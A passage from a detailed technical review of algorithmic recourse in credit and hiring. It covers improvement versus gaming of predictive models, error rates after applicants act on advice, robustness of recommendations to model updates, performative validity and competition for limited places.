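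*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, from July 2026, still assumes a known causal model and leaves uncertainty about the causal graph to future research. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, from November 2026, studies that uncertainty.

In the savings example, a lender unsure whether income affects savings could recommend the raise of 15, which works either way. In the spending example, it could recommend the raise of 12.5 in case spending rises too. With a linear model, overlooking a helpful side effect makes the applicant do more than she needs to, but overlooking a harmful one can lead to a second refusal. A cautious lender should therefore allow for any harmful side effects it suspects, and count helpful ones only if it can confirm them.

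It could also recommend changing a feature that doesn't affect the others. The applicant who is 5 short could cut her spending by 5, which would work whether or not a raise would lead her to spend more.

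## Whether an action that wins approval also improves repayment

Causal recourse predicts how an action will change an applicant's features, but not whether she will repay the loan. Ustun and colleagues warn that a flipset can therefore harm the person who receives it. Suppose a lender refuses someone who would default. If she gets the refusal reversed without becoming better able to repay, she ends up with a debt she can't pay, and the lender loses money. If the action also makes her able to repay, they both gain.

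Researchers call a favourable change in the model's decision *acceptance* and a favourable change in the real outcome *improvement*. The table shows how the applicant with five cards can have one without the other, assuming that she would currently default.

| | She would now repay | She would still default |
|---|---|---|
| **The model approves her** | She pays down her debt, which frees enough income for the instalments | She opens two accounts and leaves them empty |
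| **The model refuses her** | She moves somewhere cheaper, but the model has no feature for rent | She closes one card, which is too few |

Winning approval without becoming more likely to repay is usually called *gaming*, although a person can do this in good faith by following the lender's instructions exactly. If she would have repaid anyway, the refusal was a mistake, and opening the empty accounts corrects it without hurting anyone.

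Ustun and colleagues suggest a "filtered" flipset. The software would list every action that reverses the refusal, then use estimates of each action's effect to keep only those likely to change the true outcome. They don't build one in the paper.

### A flipset that rewards a late payment

The paper's flipset for the 28-year-old shows why a filter is needed. One row includes raising her number of payments 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. The software leaves out changes that lose points, so unless the row is a misprint, the model must add points for paying a bill two months late. Other rows have her open a twelfth line of credit and increase her use of available credit from 35.89% to 36.63%.

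The caption counts four items, but the table has five rows, so one item combines two changes, and the late payment may belong to that pair. (The caption also puts the two models in the wrong order. The table's headings fit the item counts, so this flipset belongs to the baseline model and not the one trained without young people.)

This probably happens because the different counts of late payments rise and fall together across borrowers. When features are closely correlated, a linear model can give one of them a weight with the wrong sign and lose very little accuracy. The wrong sign does harm only when somebody reads the weights as advice. Locking the feature would remove the row from the flipset, but the model would still count late payments in a borrower's favor.

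### The argument for aiming at improvement

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, argue that recourse should aim at improvement in the first place. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A model trained to predict an outcome uses any feature that helps, including features that don't cause the outcome.
2. Changing such a feature changes the prediction and leaves the outcome as it was.
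3. These changes are often easier than real improvement, so software that looks for the easiest route to approval will tend to recommend them.
4. Advice is valuable only if people can plan around it, so the lender has to honour it indefinitely or until a stated date.
5. A lender that guarantees approval for non-improving actions makes a "binding commitment to misclassification". A lender that gives no guarantee may let people work for nothing.
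6. Any accurate model will approve people who have really improved.

They illustrate this with a hospital that admits only visitors whom a model predicts to be free of Covid. In their simulation, half of the visitors have had the vaccine. Of these, 91% are free of Covid, compared with 9% of the unvaccinated, and symptoms match infection 95% of the time. (The numbers are not meant to be realistic.) The fitted model is

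score = −4.3 + 3.7 × vaccinated + 5.1 × no symptoms,

and a visitor needs a score of at least 0. Anyone without symptoms gets in, vaccinated or not, and anyone with symptoms is turned away.

A refused visitor can most easily gain admission by suppressing her symptoms with cough drops, which the researchers assign a cost of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for vaccination. About 95% of the refused visitors are infected, so the model's decision is correct for that share of them. Once they have all taken cough drops, the model admits them all, and its decision is correct for only about 5%. If the hospital then refitted the model, the new one would require vaccination, which by these numbers only about 13% of the refused visitors have had.

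The hospital could instead make the model rely less on symptoms, but the model would then be less accurate, because symptoms are highly predictive. König and colleagues prefer to keep the model as it is and change the advice.

They also argue against requiring an action to lead to both improvement and acceptance. If improvement already leads to acceptance, requiring acceptance as well adds nothing. If it doesn't, the requirement rules out a real and possibly easier way to improve, merely because the model doesn't detect the improvement. They would rather fix the model so that it does.

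### From improvement to a promise of approval

The improvement confidence of an action is the probability that the person has the good outcome after taking it:

γ(a) = P(y after the action = +1 | do(a), x).

The software then searches for the lowest-cost action whose γ reaches a chosen target, such as 95%. Like causal recourse, the method has individual and subpopulation forms.

For an unvaccinated visitor with symptoms, the subpopulation form gives vaccination a γ of 91%, the figure for everyone, while the individual form gives 99.5%. The individual figure is higher because, in the simulation's equations, the 9% of people who stay healthy without the vaccine are the same people who would catch Covid with it, and her symptoms make it nearly certain that she isn't one of them.

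She also wants to know whether the hospital will let her in. Suppose the model's output is a probability of being healthy, the hospital admits people above a threshold t, and the outputs are still right on average after people act. The chance of admission, η, then has a simple lower bound:

1. The average output among people who take the action is γ.
2. Those who get in have an output of at most 1, and the rest have at most t.
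3. So γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t, which rearranges to η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t).

With a γ of 95% and a threshold of 50%, at least 90% of people are admitted. For the visitor with a γ of 91%, the bound is 82%, while the true figure, calculated from the simulation's equations, is 87%. The bound gets much weaker as the threshold rises. If a lender approves only applicants with at least a 90% chance of repaying, a γ of 95% guarantees only that at least half of people are approved.

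The assumption that the model stays right on average holds for the subpopulation form if people change only causes of the outcome and no hidden factor affects several variables at once, but it can fail for the individual form. One of the paper's examples is a chain of three numbers, in which each number is equal to the one before it or one higher, with equal chance, up to a maximum of two. The model sees the first and last numbers and predicts the middle one.

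A person starts with 0 and 2, so her middle number must be 1, and both steps must have been rises. If she raises her first number to 1, her middle number will certainly become 2. But the model now sees only 1 and 2, and can't tell at which step the rise happened. The best possible prediction gives her a two-thirds chance of having a 2 in the middle. (The paper says one half, which is a slip.)

Premise 6 is therefore too strong, because even when a model is as accurate as its inputs allow, its predictions can fail to reflect an improvement that is certain. To fix this, König and colleagues propose a second model for people who reapply, which also uses their old profile and the actions they took.

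### How often each method led to improvement

König and colleagues compared plain counterfactual explanations, causal recourse and their own method in four simulated settings. In "all causes", all three features cause the outcome, while in "one effect", one of the three is a consequence of it. In "skill", the model predicts whether a programmer is senior from experience, education and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. "Covid" is a larger version of the hospital example. The table gives the results for the individual forms with a target of 95%, averaged over ten runs of 200 people each.

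| Setting | Method | Approved | Improved | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | Counterfactual | 100% | 41% | 3.08 |
| All causes | Causal recourse | 100% | 49% | 2.44 |
| All causes | Improvement-focused | 100% | 95% | 4.08 |
| One effect | Counterfactual | 98% | 17% | 2.28 |
| One effect | Causal recourse | 100% | 23% | 2.18 |
| One effect | Improvement-focused | 98% | 96% | 3.32 |
| Skill | Counterfactual | 100% | 0% | 1.34 |
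| Skill | Causal recourse | 100% | 0% | 0.11 |
| Skill | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid | Counterfactual | 100% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Covid | Causal recourse | 100% | 0% | 0.54 |
| Covid | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

All three methods got nearly everyone approved, but in the skill and Covid settings only the improvement-focused method improved the actual outcome the model was predicting. Programmers who followed the other methods' advice padded their GitHub profiles, while the improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more experience.

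The researchers wrote the equations themselves, decided how much effort each action took, and gave every method correct causal knowledge. In the skill setting, they set the effort at 5 for one unit of experience or education and 0.0001 for one extra GitHub commit (a saved change to the code), so gaming was certain to be the easier option. The experiment shows what happens when gaming is easy, but not how often it is easy in lending.

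An auditor could find that out for a particular model. Ustun and colleagues suggest comparing the effort recourse takes through causal features alone with the effort it takes when the person can also change an easily manipulated feature, such as social media presence. The model in the skill setting would fail this audit badly, because real improvement took about a hundred times as much effort as gaming.

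Gaming is impossible in the "all causes" setting, yet causal recourse led to improvement for only 49% of people, because the easiest action takes a person just to the threshold, which here was a 50% chance of a good outcome.

### Why recourse can raise the error rate

Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, build a general argument on this point. They compare a model's error rate with and without recourse, under two opposite assumptions about a person who moves from profile x to profile x′:

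- **Compliant:** her chance of repaying becomes P(y | x′), the same as for people who already had the new profile.
- **Defiant:** her chance of repaying stays at P(y | x), whatever her new profile suggests.

Recourse recommendations are usually meant to be of the compliant kind, according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Real cases can fall anywhere in between.

Suppose the model is as accurate as possible and approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. An applicant has a 10% chance, so refusing her is a mistake 10% of the time. She then takes the easiest action that gets her approved, which brings her exactly to the threshold. In the compliant case she now has a 50% chance of repaying, so approving her is a mistake 50% of the time. In the defiant case her chance is still 10%, so approving her is a mistake 90% of the time.

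In general, if her chance of repaying was p, the error rises by 0.5 − p in the compliant case and by twice that, 1 − 2p, in the defiant case. Both increases are positive for anyone below the threshold, so recourse makes the best possible model less accurate even when people really improve. Fokkema and colleagues prove a similar result for imperfect models, as long as the model is right about clearly more than half of the refused people who act.

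In the paper's worked example, half the population would repay, and everyone who is refused follows the advice. The error rate starts at about 12% (the paper rounds it to 0.1) and rises to 31% in the compliant case and 50% in the defiant case.

The paper calls recourse harmful whenever the error rate goes up. That seems fair in the defiant case, where 88 of every 100 refused people would get a loan and default on it. It is less clear in the compliant case, where the number who would repay rises from 12 to 50 of every 100 refused people after they act. The error rate still rises, because people who were easy to refuse correctly have become borderline cases.

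The lender does not necessarily lose money on them either. If it approves loans from the point where they break even, it also breaks even on average on applicants who take the recommended action and just reach that threshold.

The other 50 do default and are harmed. But a lender would normally want much better odds than 50%, since a default costs it far more than a repaid loan earns. If the lender required a 95% chance of repayment, only 5% of applicants who followed the advice would default. The result is a good reason to worry about advice that takes people barely over a low threshold, but a weaker reason to reject recourse altogether, which the paper comes close to doing.

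### How a lender can cancel the effect

A lender that expects people to act on its advice can raise the threshold in advance. On the scorecard from the start of the report, the lender approves anyone with at least 47 points. Suppose everyone up to 18 points short will make up the difference, and nobody further away will try. The lender can then raise the threshold to 65.

An applicant with 50 points, who would have got the loan without doing anything, now has to earn 15 more. The applicant with 29 points is 36 short instead of 18, so she gives up. The same people get loans as before recourse existed, but some of them now have to earn extra points to qualify.

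In the defiant case, Fokkema and colleagues prove that the lender's lowest possible error rate is the same with or without recourse, so the applicants' extra work achieves nothing. In the compliant case, the people who had to act become more likely to repay, and the error rate falls. This is the only case in which they find a clear benefit, but even then, this form of recourse doesn't give a loan to anyone who would have been refused without it.

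The proofs require the lender to know how much people will change to win approval, and to be able to adjust its model accordingly. That adjustment is harder for a lender that has published its threshold or promised to honour old flipsets.

### Error rates on real data

Fokkema and colleagues also tested ten kinds of model on three public datasets. Nobody knows what would have happened if the people in the data had changed, so the researchers trained a separate model to estimate each profile's chance of a good outcome, and assumed the compliant case. The table shows the error rates of four of the models before and after recourse, using Wachter and colleagues' search method. In the census data, a good outcome is a high income.

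| Model | Census | Home-equity credit | *Give Me Some Credit* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 21% → 30% | 27% → 40% | 17% → 5% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 15% → 5% | 19% → 21% | 7% → 7% |
| Naive Bayes | 18% → 76% | 29% → 45% | 18% → 6% |
| Small neural network | 16% → 36% | 28% → 46% | 7% → 7% |

If the search works for everyone, the model approves the whole population, so the second figure in each cell is the share of people with a bad outcome.

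In the home-equity data, the share of people with a bad outcome fell from 52% to 40% after they followed advice from logistic regression. Yet the error rate got worse, so the error rate alone is a poor measure of harm.

In the census data, 76% of people had a low income before following advice from naive Bayes, a simple model that treats features as independent, and 76% still did afterwards, even under the assumption most favourable to recourse. Yet the model predicted a high income for everyone who had followed the advice.

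Only 7% of people in the *Give Me Some Credit* dataset had a bad outcome, so logistic regression made more mistakes than a lender that approved everybody, and recourse helped by reversing its refusals. The estimates for some models on this dataset are also very noisy. Gradient-boosted trees performed well throughout, but the researchers also used gradient-boosted trees as their stand-in for the truth, which may have inflated the trees' results.

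### Changing the model as well as the advice

Strategic classification, a neighbouring field, studies models whose subjects change their features to get better decisions. It usually aims to design a model that resists manipulation, while recourse research tries to help people make such changes. Both fields can study the same behaviour. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) gives the example of paying off debt to raise a credit score, which also makes the borrower more creditworthy.

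Advice focused on improving repayment doesn't remove the shortcuts from the model, and applicants can still find them, so a lender that wants to prevent gaming also has to examine the model.

*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) models this as a repeated game in which users can improve or fake, and institutions can be more or less demanding. Recourse can push users towards real improvement, but some results depend on how many users are improving at the start. The model assumes that demanding institutions, which offer recourse, can detect people who cheat after receiving it. When less demanding institutions dominate, users go back to faking because it is easier and still works.

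*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, from July 2026, designs the model and the advice together. The lender predicts a score as a weighted sum of features, ⟨w, x⟩, and recommends the action with the best balance of extra score and effort:

a = (κ/2) C⁻¹ G w.

C records how hard each feature is to change, G describes how a change in one feature affects the others, and κ sets how strongly people respond. A second set of effects determines how much the true outcome changes. The lender trains a model, simulates everyone's response, retrains on the result, and repeats the simulation and retraining until the model stops changing. The paper proves that this process converges if κ is small enough.

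The researchers tried this on simulated loan applicants and on credit card data from Taiwan. The resulting models predicted outcomes after recourse better than an ordinary model, and their advantage grew with κ. Retraining settled within a few rounds at every tested value of κ on the Taiwanese data, but never settled on the simulated data when κ was 5 or more. The proof covers only values up to about 0.00000001, so it has little bearing on either case.

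The paper says that its approach reduces the incentive to game, but it never reports how much of the recommended action raises the score without raising the outcome. There are also problems with the set-up:

- The formula for the action doesn't contain x, so everyone gets the same advice, and everyone's features and outcomes shift by the same amounts. A least-squares model with an adjustable constant could absorb such a shift by changing the constant, and would keep all its weights on gameable features. The paper's model has no constant.
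- As printed, the outcomes seem to be the wrong way round. In the simulated data, the score falls as income and savings rise. In the Taiwanese data, it appears to be the predicted probability of *default*. Since the advice is designed to raise the score, it would be making people worse borrowers.

If the signs are only printing errors, the findings on retraining still hold. But the outcomes after recourse come from the researchers' own equations, so the experiments can't show that anyone would repay more often.

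### What a lender has to know

Unknown causal graphs are a problem here too. König and colleagues reply, much as Karimi and colleagues did, that any guidance on how to act requires causal knowledge.

It is harder to predict whether an action will improve repayment than whether it will win approval. To predict approval, a lender needs to know how the applicant's features affect one another, and it can check the prediction by running its own model. Predicting repayment also requires knowing how those features affect repayment, and the lender can check that prediction only by making the loan and waiting to see whether the applicant repays.

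A less demanding version needs only a list of the features that cause repayment. König and colleagues show that if people change only those features, and again no hidden factor affects several variables, the chance of a good outcome is at least as high as the score the advice guarantees. A lender that approves at 90% could therefore treat every non-causal feature as locked, run ordinary subpopulation recourse, and expect at least 90% of those who follow the advice to repay. This is close to the filtered flipset that Ustun and colleagues proposed.

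Hidden factors can make an action seem to improve repayment more than it does. For example, careful people may both save more and repay more reliably, so savings would predict repayment partly because they are a sign of carefulness. An applicant who saves only because the lender told her to would then be a worse risk than her new profile suggests. Estimates based on existing loan records have the same problem. A lender could avoid it by offering the advice to a random half of refused applicants and comparing the two groups' later repayment, but it would have to lend to people in both groups.

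Locking the non-causal features also has a downside for applicants. Someone who could win approval only by changing those features will appear to have no recourse. If she would have defaulted, she is better off without the loan, but if the refusal was a mistake, the lender has hidden her only way to correct it.

### When gaming is justified

Current credit practice allows some gaming. Ustun and colleagues point out that US refusal notices are meant partly to teach consumers how to get credit, and that credit bureaus offer simulators where people can look for ways to raise their scores.

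König and colleagues allow in a footnote that gaming may be justified when a model performs a morally questionable task. Suppose an employer uses a model to predict which applicants will never ask for parental leave. "Improvement" would mean becoming less likely to have children, or less willing to take time off for them. An applicant who games this model by leaving something off her CV does nothing wrong, and advising her to improve would be worse than giving her no advice.

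Improvement is worth aiming at only if the institution may reasonably ask people to change the outcome being predicted. Loan repayment usually meets this condition. Hiring is a harder case, because "a good employee" is vague and the model has to predict a substitute, such as a manager's rating. An applicant who learns to please that manager has improved by this measure, whether or not she does the job better.

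Someone judged by such a model may be better served by contesting the decision than by any recommendation.

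## Whether the promise of approval holds over time

A recommendation leads to approval only if the lender still uses the same decision rule when the applicant returns. Karimi and colleagues note in their survey that recourse research usually leaves this assumption unstated, along with the assumption that nothing changes except through the applicant's actions. But acting on the advice takes time. In *Setting the Right Expectations*, Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023) give the example of a borrower who might need six months to a year to raise a credit score that is 50 points too low.

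By the time a person has followed the advice and reapplies, the lender's rule for approving loans may have changed. The lender may have replaced its model because the economy or its customers changed. People who followed the advice may have altered the data that the lender uses to fit its next model. If the lender has only a fixed number of loans to give, other applicants' improvements can also raise the score needed to get one.

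### When the lender replaces the model

The applicant with five cards can close two of them to reach the threshold of 47 points exactly. Suppose the lender refits its scorecard in the meantime, and the deduction per card rises from 9 points to 10. With three cards and $3,250 of debt, she now has 44 points, so the lender refuses her again even though she did everything it asked.

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, were the first to measure how often this happens. They trained a model on one dataset and generated recommendations for the people it refused. They trained a second model of the same type on a different version of the data and counted how many of the recommendations it rejected. The pairs of datasets were bail decisions from 1978 and 1980, school students in Jordan and Kuwait, and the German credit data before and after a correction of coding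 errors. The table shows the share of recommendations that failed, for the integer program of Ustun and colleagues (IP) and the search method of Wachter and colleagues (W). A dash means the method found no recommendations to test.

| Model | Bail, IP | Bail, W | Students, IP | Students, W | German, IP | German, W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 97% | 98% | 77% | 66% | 8% | 4% |
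| Support vector machine | 3% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest | 0% | 1% | – | 76% | 35% | 37% |
| XGBoost | 0% | 0% | – | 57% | 8% | 24% |

The failure rates swing between 0% and 100%, and neither method is consistently safer. This is probably because the easiest action takes a person only just past the threshold, so nearly every recommendation still works if the new boundary is slightly more lenient, and nearly every one fails if it is slightly stricter. Rawal and colleagues also saw this pattern in simulated data, where shifting the population's averages in one direction left the recommendations valid and shifting them in the other invalidated up to 100% of them.

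Recommendations can fail under a new model even when both the old and new models are accurate. Both logistic regression models for bail were right about at least 94% of people, yet almost all the recommendations based on the first failed under the second. Causal recourse didn't reliably prevent such failures. On the German data, none of its recommendations failed under logistic regression, but 96% failed under a random forest.

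The student results are weak evidence about ordinary updates, because each dataset covers fewer than 130 people and no school would replace a model of Jordanian students with one of Kuwaiti students. The bail data come closest to a real update. In those data, nearly all the advice remained valid under random forests and XGBoost, but almost none did under logistic regression. Under the support vector machine, the result depended on which method had produced the advice.

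Rawal and colleagues also prove that easier recommendations are more likely to fail, assuming that extra effort tends to take a person further past the threshold. Extra effort doesn't always do this. The applicant's three options all bring her to exactly 47 points, so the hardest leaves her with no more margin than the easiest.

### Advice built to survive a new model

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed the first method that deliberately builds in a margin against model changes. Their method, ROAR, looks for the new profile x″ that minimises

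max_{δ ∈ Δ} ℓ(f_{w+δ}(x″), 1) + λ cost(x, x″).

Δ is the set of changes to the model's weights that the designer wants to guard against, and ℓ measures how far the changed model is from approving x″. The search finds the change in Δ that raises ℓ the most, adjusts x″ to lower ℓ under that change, and repeats both steps until x″ converges. For a neural network, ROAR uses a linear approximation of the network near the person's features.

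Suppose each weight on the scorecard can move by up to 1 point, while the threshold and the starting 100 points stay the same. In the worst case, someone with three cards and $3,250 of debt would lose 3 + 3.25 = 6.25 points, and her score would fall from 47 to 40.75. If she closed one more card, her worst possible score would be 50.75, so robust advice would be to close three cards instead of two.

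Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on the two versions of the German data, on 2,102 small business loans made in California between 1989 and 2012, and on 649 students at two Portuguese schools. The table gives the results for logistic regression. "Cost" is the sum of the changes to the features, measured on a common scale, and "still valid" is the share of recommendations that worked under the second model.

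| Method | German: cost | Still valid | Business loans: cost | Still valid | Students: cost | Still valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 1.02 | 54% | 3.57 | 31% | 8.37 | 29% |
| Integer program | 0.85 | 53% | 1.50 | 16% | 5.29 | 43% |
| ROAR | 3.13 | 94% | 3.14 | 98% | 10.88 | 67% |

ROAR's advice was much more durable, but its recommendations cost between 2.1 and 3.7 times as much as the integer program's. When Upadhyay and colleagues used costs learned from simulated pairwise comparisons, the ratio was about four on all three datasets. These results contradict their claim that ROAR makes advice more durable without substantially increasing the cost.

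### The price of robustness in 2025 and 2026

Later work has tried to reduce this burden. *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) computes the best robust action exactly for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression. It also limits the combined change in the weights, instead of letting every weight move against the applicant at once. On the scorecard, a combined limit of 1 point would put 3.25 of her points at risk instead of 6.25.

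On real datasets, the algorithm lowered the price of recourse compared with both the harsher worst case and existing algorithms for the milder one, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. Some of the reduction relative to the harsher worst case comes from guarding against fewer models, which is worthwhile only if the lender is unlikely to adopt one of the models left out.

Ahmed and colleagues repeated the German credit test in 2026 with seven methods designed for robustness. These are their results for a small neural network:

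| Method | Valid under the first model | Valid under both models |
|---|---|---|
| LARR | 100% | 100% |
| RBR | 100% | 76% |
| TReX | 100% | 70% |
| CVAS | 92% | 70% |
| ROAR | 90% | 68% |
| APAS | 92% | 42% |
| PROBE | 60% | 34% |

Even with methods built for the purpose, roughly a third of people or more would usually either follow the advice and still be refused, or get no working advice at all. LARR looks like the exception, but on a dataset about reoffending it failed to find a single valid recommendation under the same type of neural network. Its recommendations can also require much larger changes. On *Give Me Some Credit* with a linear model, they were nine times as far from the person's current profile as the Wachter method's. PROBE's were the closest of the robust methods, at 1.6 times as far.

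In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) argue that the burden of robust recourse falls unevenly. They consider all the models that are about as accurate as the current one, any of which the lender might adopt next, and count a recommendation as robust if at least a share p of those models would approve the person who follows it. Accurate models tend to agree only where the data leave little doubt, so a high p directs everyone towards profiles where good borrowers heavily outnumber bad ones. Those profiles mostly reflect how the majority lives. Based on 7,020 experiments on 39 datasets, they report that demanding more robustness worsened existing disparities between groups.

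They also point out that the definition treats the next model as a random draw, but the lender picks it. A lender with several equally accurate candidates could choose one that approves applicants who followed the lender's earlier advice. Suppose each candidate independently has a 70% chance of approving an applicant who followed a certain recommendation. With three candidates, the chance that at least one would approve the applicant is 1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%, with no extra work from the applicant.

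The gain would be smaller for a real lender, because a single model has to work for everyone whose advice is still outstanding. Choosing among models also can't help an applicant if conditions have changed so much that every accurate model would refuse her.

### When advice undoes itself

Recourse can also cause the change that invalidates it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that uses a model to screen applicants for programming jobs. The model has learned that good candidates have either a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub. A refused applicant can earn the degree or run a tool that automatically posts changes to GitHub every day. If enough people run the tool, GitHub activity stops being a sign of skill and the next model no longer uses it.

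Suppose 80% of active GitHub users were skilled before anyone gave advice, 10% of the refused applicants are skilled, and the company invites people with at least a 50% chance of being skilled. Once applicants with automatic posts make up more than 43% of active users, fewer than half of active users are skilled, so the next model refuses all active users, including the genuine ones.

The company fits a new model on a mixture of its old data and data from people who followed the advice. The advice has performative validity if the best possible new model still approves everyone whom the old model would approve, whatever the proportions of the mixture.

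The company has no reason to start treating a profile differently if, once it knows someone has that profile, knowing what she did in response to the advice wouldn't help it predict her outcome. For example, this condition would be met if people who earned a degree because of the advice were just as likely to be good programmers as other people with the same profile.

König and colleagues prove that, if no hidden factor affects several variables, only two things can break this condition, and both involve consequences of the outcome. GitHub activity is a consequence of skill, whereas a degree is one of its causes. One way to break the condition is to advise people to change a consequence, as with the automatic posts. The other is for the company to use a consequence when deciding whom to refuse or what to recommend, even if it recommends getting a degree.

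The paper illustrates this less obvious second route with an example. Half of the applicants have a degree. Applicants' autonomy, which the company can't observe, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one need more than 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, while among people without a degree, only the qualified are active.

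1. Of the people with a degree, 55% are qualified, so a company with a 50% threshold invites them all. It refuses only the people with neither a degree nor any activity, whose autonomy is at most 0.55.
2. The refused applicants all get degrees. Those with autonomy above 0.45 are now qualified, which is 0.10/0.55 = 18% of them.
3. On paper, they look the same as everyone else with a degree. If they make up a fifth of that group, the share who are qualified falls to 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 18% = 47.6%. (The paper prints 48.4%.)
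4. The new model refuses everybody with a degree, including people who had one all along.

The advice in this example was poor to begin with, since only 18% of the people who followed it became qualified. A company using improvement-focused recourse with a target of 50% would not have given this advice if it could predict the effect on each individual. If it knew only the average effect of a degree, it would have estimated a 55% chance of becoming qualified and might have recommended the degree.

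König and colleagues also prove that advice to change only causes is performatively valid if the unobserved influences are drawn afresh before the person reapplies, or if they stay the same and enter the equations in a simple way, such as by addition in a linear model.

### Acceptance after refitting

König and colleagues then simulated applicants who followed three kinds of advice: counterfactual explanations, causal recourse and improvement-focused recourse. They refitted the model on data in which a third of the records came from people who had acted. The table shows how the acceptance rate of people who followed the advice changed, in percentage points, when the refitted model replaced the original. The last two columns cover the individual forms of the methods.

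| Setting | Counterfactual | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, noise added | −94 | −93 | 0 |
| Linear, noise multiplied | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, noise added | −88 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, noise multiplied | −1 | −16 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College admissions | −81 | −81 | 0 |

The paper reports only the changes in acceptance rates, but these limit what the rates can be. In the college admissions setting, a drop of 81 points means the original model accepted at least 81% of these people and the refitted model accepted at most 19%. For counterfactual explanations, the original rate should be close to 100%, because the method proposes only profiles that the original model accepts.

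The methods differ so sharply partly because the researchers made consequences easier to change than causes, so that counterfactual explanations and causal recourse would recommend changing consequences. The researchers also assumed that everyone followed the advice. The college setting uses equations fitted to real students' grades, but the students who act on the advice are simulated. The fourth row shows that advice to change a consequence doesn't always fail, even when everyone takes it.

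In an earlier study, *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, Altmeyer and colleagues (2023) simulated repeated rounds of advice and refitting to test whether recourse shifts the data and the model enough to burden the people and institutions involved. According to Fonseca and colleagues, a batch of people carries out the advice exactly in each round, the model is refitted on all the data so far, and the approval threshold moves considerably over time. The simulation guarantees approval to everyone who follows the advice, so it can't show how often they would be refused.

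### When places are limited

Advice to an applicant can fail even if the model never changes. Suppose a lender makes three one-year loans each year to the highest-scoring applicants. Five people apply, with scores of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50. The lender approves the first three and tells the other two that they need 71 to beat the lowest successful score. Both reach 71, and all five apply again the next year. If the other scores haven't changed, only one of the two can get a loan, because the applicants with 90 and 80 get the first two.

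| First-year score | First-year decision | If both refused applicants reach 71 | If both reach 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | approved | 90, approved | 90, approved |
| 80 | approved | 80, approved | 80, refused |
| 70 | approved | 70, refused | 70, refused |
| 60 | refused | 71, 50% chance | 81, approved |
| 50 | refused | 71, 50% chance | 81, approved |

With both at 71, only one loan is left for the two of them. The lender has to refuse one, who has raised their score by 11 or 21 points for nothing, and the person on 70 loses their loan without having done anything differently. With a target of 81, both refused applicants would get loans, but two other people would lose theirs. Those two could then raise their own scores, and so on, but the lender would still make only three loans.

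Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, studies this problem on four real datasets and two simulated populations. The lender accepts a fixed share of applicants, 40% by default. Refused applicants act if they can reach their target within a limit on effort, and the lender then resets the threshold. When everyone aimed at the old threshold, their effort made them hardly more likely to be accepted than if nobody had acted.

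Higher targets worked better but required much more effort. On Californian income data, Jabbari raised the budget from 0.25 to 1.5. The share of refused applicants who were approved rose from 9.6% to 51.4%, while the average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11. Setting one common target achieved about the same success with an effort of 0.61, so the tailored targets were inefficient here.

The number of places also limits how many refused applicants can succeed, whatever target they are given. If the lender accepts a share α of applicants, at most α/(1 − α) of those refused can get in later, even if they replace everyone who was accepted. With α = 20%, the limit is 25%.

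Those losses can be large. On the German credit data, 31.2% of the applicants initially refused got in when everyone followed the advice. They make up about 60% of all applicants, so they took roughly 19 of every 40 places, and nearly half of the people who would otherwise have had a place must have lost it. Jabbari acknowledges that this can happen, but the method counts only the costs and successes of people who were initially refused.

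The method can also withhold advice from some people who could reach the old threshold. In one simulated population, advising all of them raised the average effort by half, from 0.148 to 0.223, but raised the share accepted only from 13.9% to 14.4%. Withholding advice therefore avoided much wasted effort, but it also determines who gets a chance. On US census data, the method gave advice to 84% of eligible men and 67% of eligible women, and raised men's acceptance rate by 23 percentage points and women's by 11.

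In 2023, Fonseca and colleagues simulated applicants competing for places over many rounds. Successful applicants leave and new ones arrive, so nobody loses a place they already have, but newcomers can take the place that a returning applicant was working towards. Refused applicants may follow their advice exactly, do more or less than advised, or ignore it. They define reliability as the probability that an applicant who follows the advice then gets a place. Across nine combinations of settings and 50 rounds, recourse was rarely reliable.

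Competition matters most for university places and jobs, where the numbers are fixed. A lender can often make more loans if more people qualify, so one borrower's success doesn't have to come at another's expense.

### Who pays to keep the promise

Rawal and colleagues consider it essential that an institution honours the advice it gives, because otherwise it harms the people who relied on it and loses credibility. There are several ways to make advice more dependable, and they place the burden on different people.

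| Remedy | If the lender replaces the model | If followers change the data | If places are limited | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Works for small changes | Fails if the model drops the feature | Helps some applicants at others' expense | Applicants, through extra work |
| Expiry date | Leaves less time for changes | Leaves less time for changes | Leaves less time for rivals to improve | Applicants who need longer |
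| Binding guarantee | Works | Works | Works only with extra or reserved places | The lender, or other applicants |
| Advice limited to causes | No direct protection | Usually works | No protection | Applicants, through harder tasks |

A safety margin is the easiest remedy for a lender because the applicant does all the extra work. But it doesn't protect the applicant against some changes to the model. For example, if the next model ignores GitHub activity, posting twice as much won't help.

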